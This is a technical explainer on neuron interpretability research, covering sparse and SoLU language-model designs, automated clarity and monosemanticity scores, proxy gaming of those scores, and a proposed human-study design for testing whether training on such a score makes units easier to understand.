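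Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the inputs (3, 5) for text A and (2, 0) for text B. Without the denominator, the first neuron's activation is 3e³ ≈ 60 for A and 2e² ≈ 15 for B, so A is the stronger example. With the denominator, the activations are 0.36 and 1.76, so B is stronger. Two models that always give the same answers could therefore have different example sets, and different clarity scores, for the same neuron. Some of SoLU's advantage may come from how the activations are read, and showing people the same neurons with and without the denominator would reveal how much.

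*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) also gave early evidence that clearer neurons need not make a model worse. Very small networks could reach the same loss with more or less polysemantic neurons, depending on which solution training reached. The less polysemantic solutions had moderately negative biases. A bias is a number added to a neuron's input before the activation function. With a bias of −0.6 and a ReLU, interference of 0.5 from an unrelated feature has no effect, while a real signal of 1 still produces an activation of 0.4. Adding neurons also reduced polysemanticity, but the larger models took more compute to run.

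Findings conflict on how the clarity of neurons relates to a network's performance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity. The survey treats whether to encourage monosemanticity as an open question.

### Recent sparse designs

Newer designs for language models usually restrict how many neurons or weights a model can use at once. Most of the published evidence for them comes from programs or other language models:

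| Work | Restriction during training | Main result | How it was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Weakens spread-out activations | Understandable neurons rise from 35% to 60% | People, in blinded tests |
| Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) | Only the most relevant units stay active | Explanation score rises from 0.41 to 0.46 | GPT-4o mini |
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) | Most weights are zero | Circuits about 16 times smaller | Circuit size |
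| Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) | Eight active neurons per MLP layer | Explanation score of 0.866, against 0.605 | GPT-4o mini |

In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao and colleagues added gates that let through only the k most relevant neurons and attention units. The training loss combines the model's errors with and without the gates, and the finished model runs without them. The gates choose units according to the input, which should encourage specialisation. They contrast this with dropout, which switches off units at random and so encourages units to duplicate one another.

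With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the neurons of one restricted model had an average simulation score (the correlation between predicted and actual activations) of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. But the restricted model was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between, was 6.66 instead of 5.73, an increase of 16%. The paper reports increases of no more than 20% across its models, but its table implies that the largest was 22%.

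The loss in performance makes the small gain harder to interpret, because a less capable model may have simpler neurons. For example, the average MIS of a ResNet-50 peaked after one epoch of training. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model whose perplexity is also 6.66.

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* restricts connections instead of neurons. A circuit here is the smallest part of a model that can still perform a given task, such as a simple text completion. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Removing only the few nodes in a circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

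A small circuit has fewer parts to study, but someone still has to work out what each one does. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Circuits can also change while the scores of single neurons stay the same. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) tested TopoLoss, a training penalty that gives neurons a spatial arrangement. Neurons with related functions formed clusters, but individual neurons became no more selective, so a per-unit score alone would not show the penalty's effect.

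### The Sparse Transformer

*Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov and colleagues, reports the largest gain among these designs. Its model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each. For each token, the model keeps only the eight strongest neurons in each layer and sets the rest to exactly zero. Features therefore cannot be hidden in weak activations that a later step amplifies, as they could with SoLU. They can still be spread over the eight active neurons or move to the attention layers.

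The automated score is a version of detection, in which GPT-4o mini judges whether each of 20 excerpts activates a neuron, and half of them do. The sparse model's average accuracy over 100 random neurons was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary dense model with the same loss. The paper describes the difference as a 43% improvement. But guessing scores 0.5, so the sparse model is 0.366 above guessing and the dense model is 0.105 above it, a ratio of about 3.5.

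The dense model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer, one-eighth as many as the sparse model. To separate the effects of width and sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues also scored a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer. It reached 0.667, so extra width explains only a small part of the gain. Results from the paper's 35 models, all trained on short children's stories, suggest that a moderate increase in width can make up for sparsity. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same.

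The human evidence is much weaker. The researchers examined 20 random neurons and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as planning verbs or loud noises. Even if they judged all 20 correctly, the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. They also knew which model the neurons came from, whereas the judges of SoLU's neurons did not.

Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that their automated score agrees closely with people's judgments. However, in Paulo and Belrose's study, detection agreed only moderately with people's judgments. The gap between 0.605 and 0.866 is probably too large to be an artefact of the judge, but a human study would still be needed to show how much easier the sparse neurons are to understand.

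### Training directly on a similarity score

Published examples of a network trained directly on clarity or a similar score are hard to find. Clarity is awkward to use as a training loss because it depends on which 30 images rank highest. A small change to the weights usually leaves those images the same, so the score doesn't change until one image replaces another, and then it jumps.

The MonoSemanticity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem. Because it weights images by activation, it changes smoothly. The paper uses it for evaluation, but it could also serve as a training loss. Leaving aside the step that rescales the activations, its slope with respect to the activation aᵢ of one image is

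slope = (2/D) · (sum of aⱼ · (cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) − MS) over all j ≠ i),

where MS is the current score and D is the sum of aᵢaⱼ over all ordered pairs of different images. Training would raise an image's activation if the image is more similar than the current score, on average, to the other images that activate the unit. Otherwise, training would lower it.

In the earlier example, two cats and a car have activations of 1, 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.55. For the car, the sum is (0 − 0.55) + (0.28 − 0.55) = −0.82, so its activation falls. For the two cats, the sums are 0.14 and 0.28, so their activations rise, and the unit gradually becomes a cat detector.

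A researcher would want this result, but it depends on the embedding model placing cats together and cars elsewhere. If the model instead groups photographs with grassy backgrounds together, the same rule produces a grass detector. The unit learns to respond to one region of the embedding model's space, whether or not a person would see a theme there.

Training could also raise the score in simpler ways. A unit that activates only on two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and so does every copy of it. The training would therefore need to keep units active on a reasonable number of images and limit redundancy. These additions would introduce their own errors, which training could also exploit.

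### When a proxy stops working

A correlation between a score and human ratings may not hold once networks are trained to raise the score. Suppose training can add h to a network's score by making its units easier for people to understand, and e by exploiting quirks of the embedding model. Suppose these changes add h² and e²/5 to the classification loss, so the same gain in score raises the loss less when it comes from exploiting quirks. If training rewards the total increase with a weight of λ, the best solution is h = λ/2 and e = 5λ/2, which means that five-sixths of the increase doesn't make the units easier to understand.

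The correlation in ordinary networks can still be high in this case, because their training didn't reward the quirks. The activation penalty that Dreyer and colleagues used avoids the most direct version of this problem, since it doesn't involve an embedding model. But a researcher who tries hundreds of penalties and keeps the one that gives the highest clarity would bring back some of the problem.

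Research on topic models provides a precedent. A topic model sorts the vocabulary of a collection of texts into topics, each represented by its most typical words, such as "court, judge, trial, appeal". To get topics that make sense to people, researchers for years used automated coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur together. Earlier studies had found that these scores agreed with human judgements.

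In 2021, Alexander Hoyle and colleagues compared newer neural topic models with an older method, using both automated coherence scores and human judgments. Some of the neural models had higher coherence scores, but they did not show the same advantage in people's ratings or in how well people could spot a word that didn't belong. Scores that researchers had validated on earlier models were therefore unreliable for the newer ones.

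A topic's top words correspond closely to a neuron's strongest examples, and how often words occur together corresponds closely to the similarity of embeddings. The main difference is that an embedding model captures far more than word counts do, so its errors may be harder to exploit and also harder to notice.

### How to test whether training helped

A convincing test would compare networks trained with and without the activation penalty. ResNet34 is a good candidate because the penalty affected its scores most. The researchers should choose λ before collecting any human answers and train several networks of each kind from different random starting points.

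Testing units from several training runs is more informative than testing the same number from one run. Suppose people's results vary between units with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the true averages of repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing 160 units from one network of each kind would reliably detect a difference of about 9 points. Testing 40 units from each of four networks of each kind would require the same number of answers and reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points.

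The networks also need equal accuracy. The simplest approach is to train with several values of λ and use the largest one that leaves accuracy unchanged, but the ImageNet subset is too small to reveal a slight loss. It has 50 test images for each of 37 classes, so an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.7 points. Using the full dataset's 50,000 validation images reduces the error to 0.13 points. If accuracy falls at every useful value of λ, the researchers can compare the penalised network with both an ordinary network of the same width and a smaller one of equal accuracy.

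To check the automated scores, the researchers should use an embedding model that wasn't used in training or to choose λ. Clarity might rise by 15 points with DINOv2 but by only 5 with DreamSim. Before comparing these gains, the researchers would need to adjust the two scales, for example by dividing each gain by the spread of scores among ordinary units. If the DINOv2 gain is still much larger, much of it may be specific to that model. Agreement between the two models is encouraging but can't replace a human test, because they may share errors.

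The human test needs new participants, who shouldn't know which network a unit comes from. If each person sees units from both kinds of network, differences in effort between people will largely cancel out. The two-choice matching test is a poor option because its baseline depends on the network. The clicking and description tasks used by Colin and colleagues avoid this problem and are affordable. About 440 participants each received $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, or roughly $1,300 in total for six models. Colin and colleagues also rescored the clicks with a second method for locating features, and the models ranked in broadly the same order. The same check matters here because a penalty might change the heatmaps as well as the units.

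Finally, the researchers should check where the network now represents the information that the penalty displaced. A penalty on the penultimate layer may make its units clear but those in the layer before it more mixed, so the researchers should score every layer. Within the penalised layer, measuring clarity in lower activation bands could reveal features that now activate only weakly, as some do in the SoLU models.

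Another check is to silence all the units with a clear theme and measure accuracy again. If accuracy hardly falls, the remaining units carry enough information for the task, and the clear ones are a poor guide to what the network relies on. This test needs a baseline in which the same number of random units are silenced, because a wide layer can lose many units of any kind with little loss of accuracy.

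The combination of results determines what the change achieved:

| Clarity with the original embedding model | Clarity with the new one | People's results | Accuracy without the clear units | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Better | Falls sharply | The units are easier to understand, and the network depends on them |
| Higher | Higher | Better | Hardly falls | The clear units are real, but the network can work without them |
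| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | Either | The embedding models share an error, or people already understood the units |
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | Either | The gain is specific to the original embedding model |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Better | Either | The change helped people in a way that the score misses |
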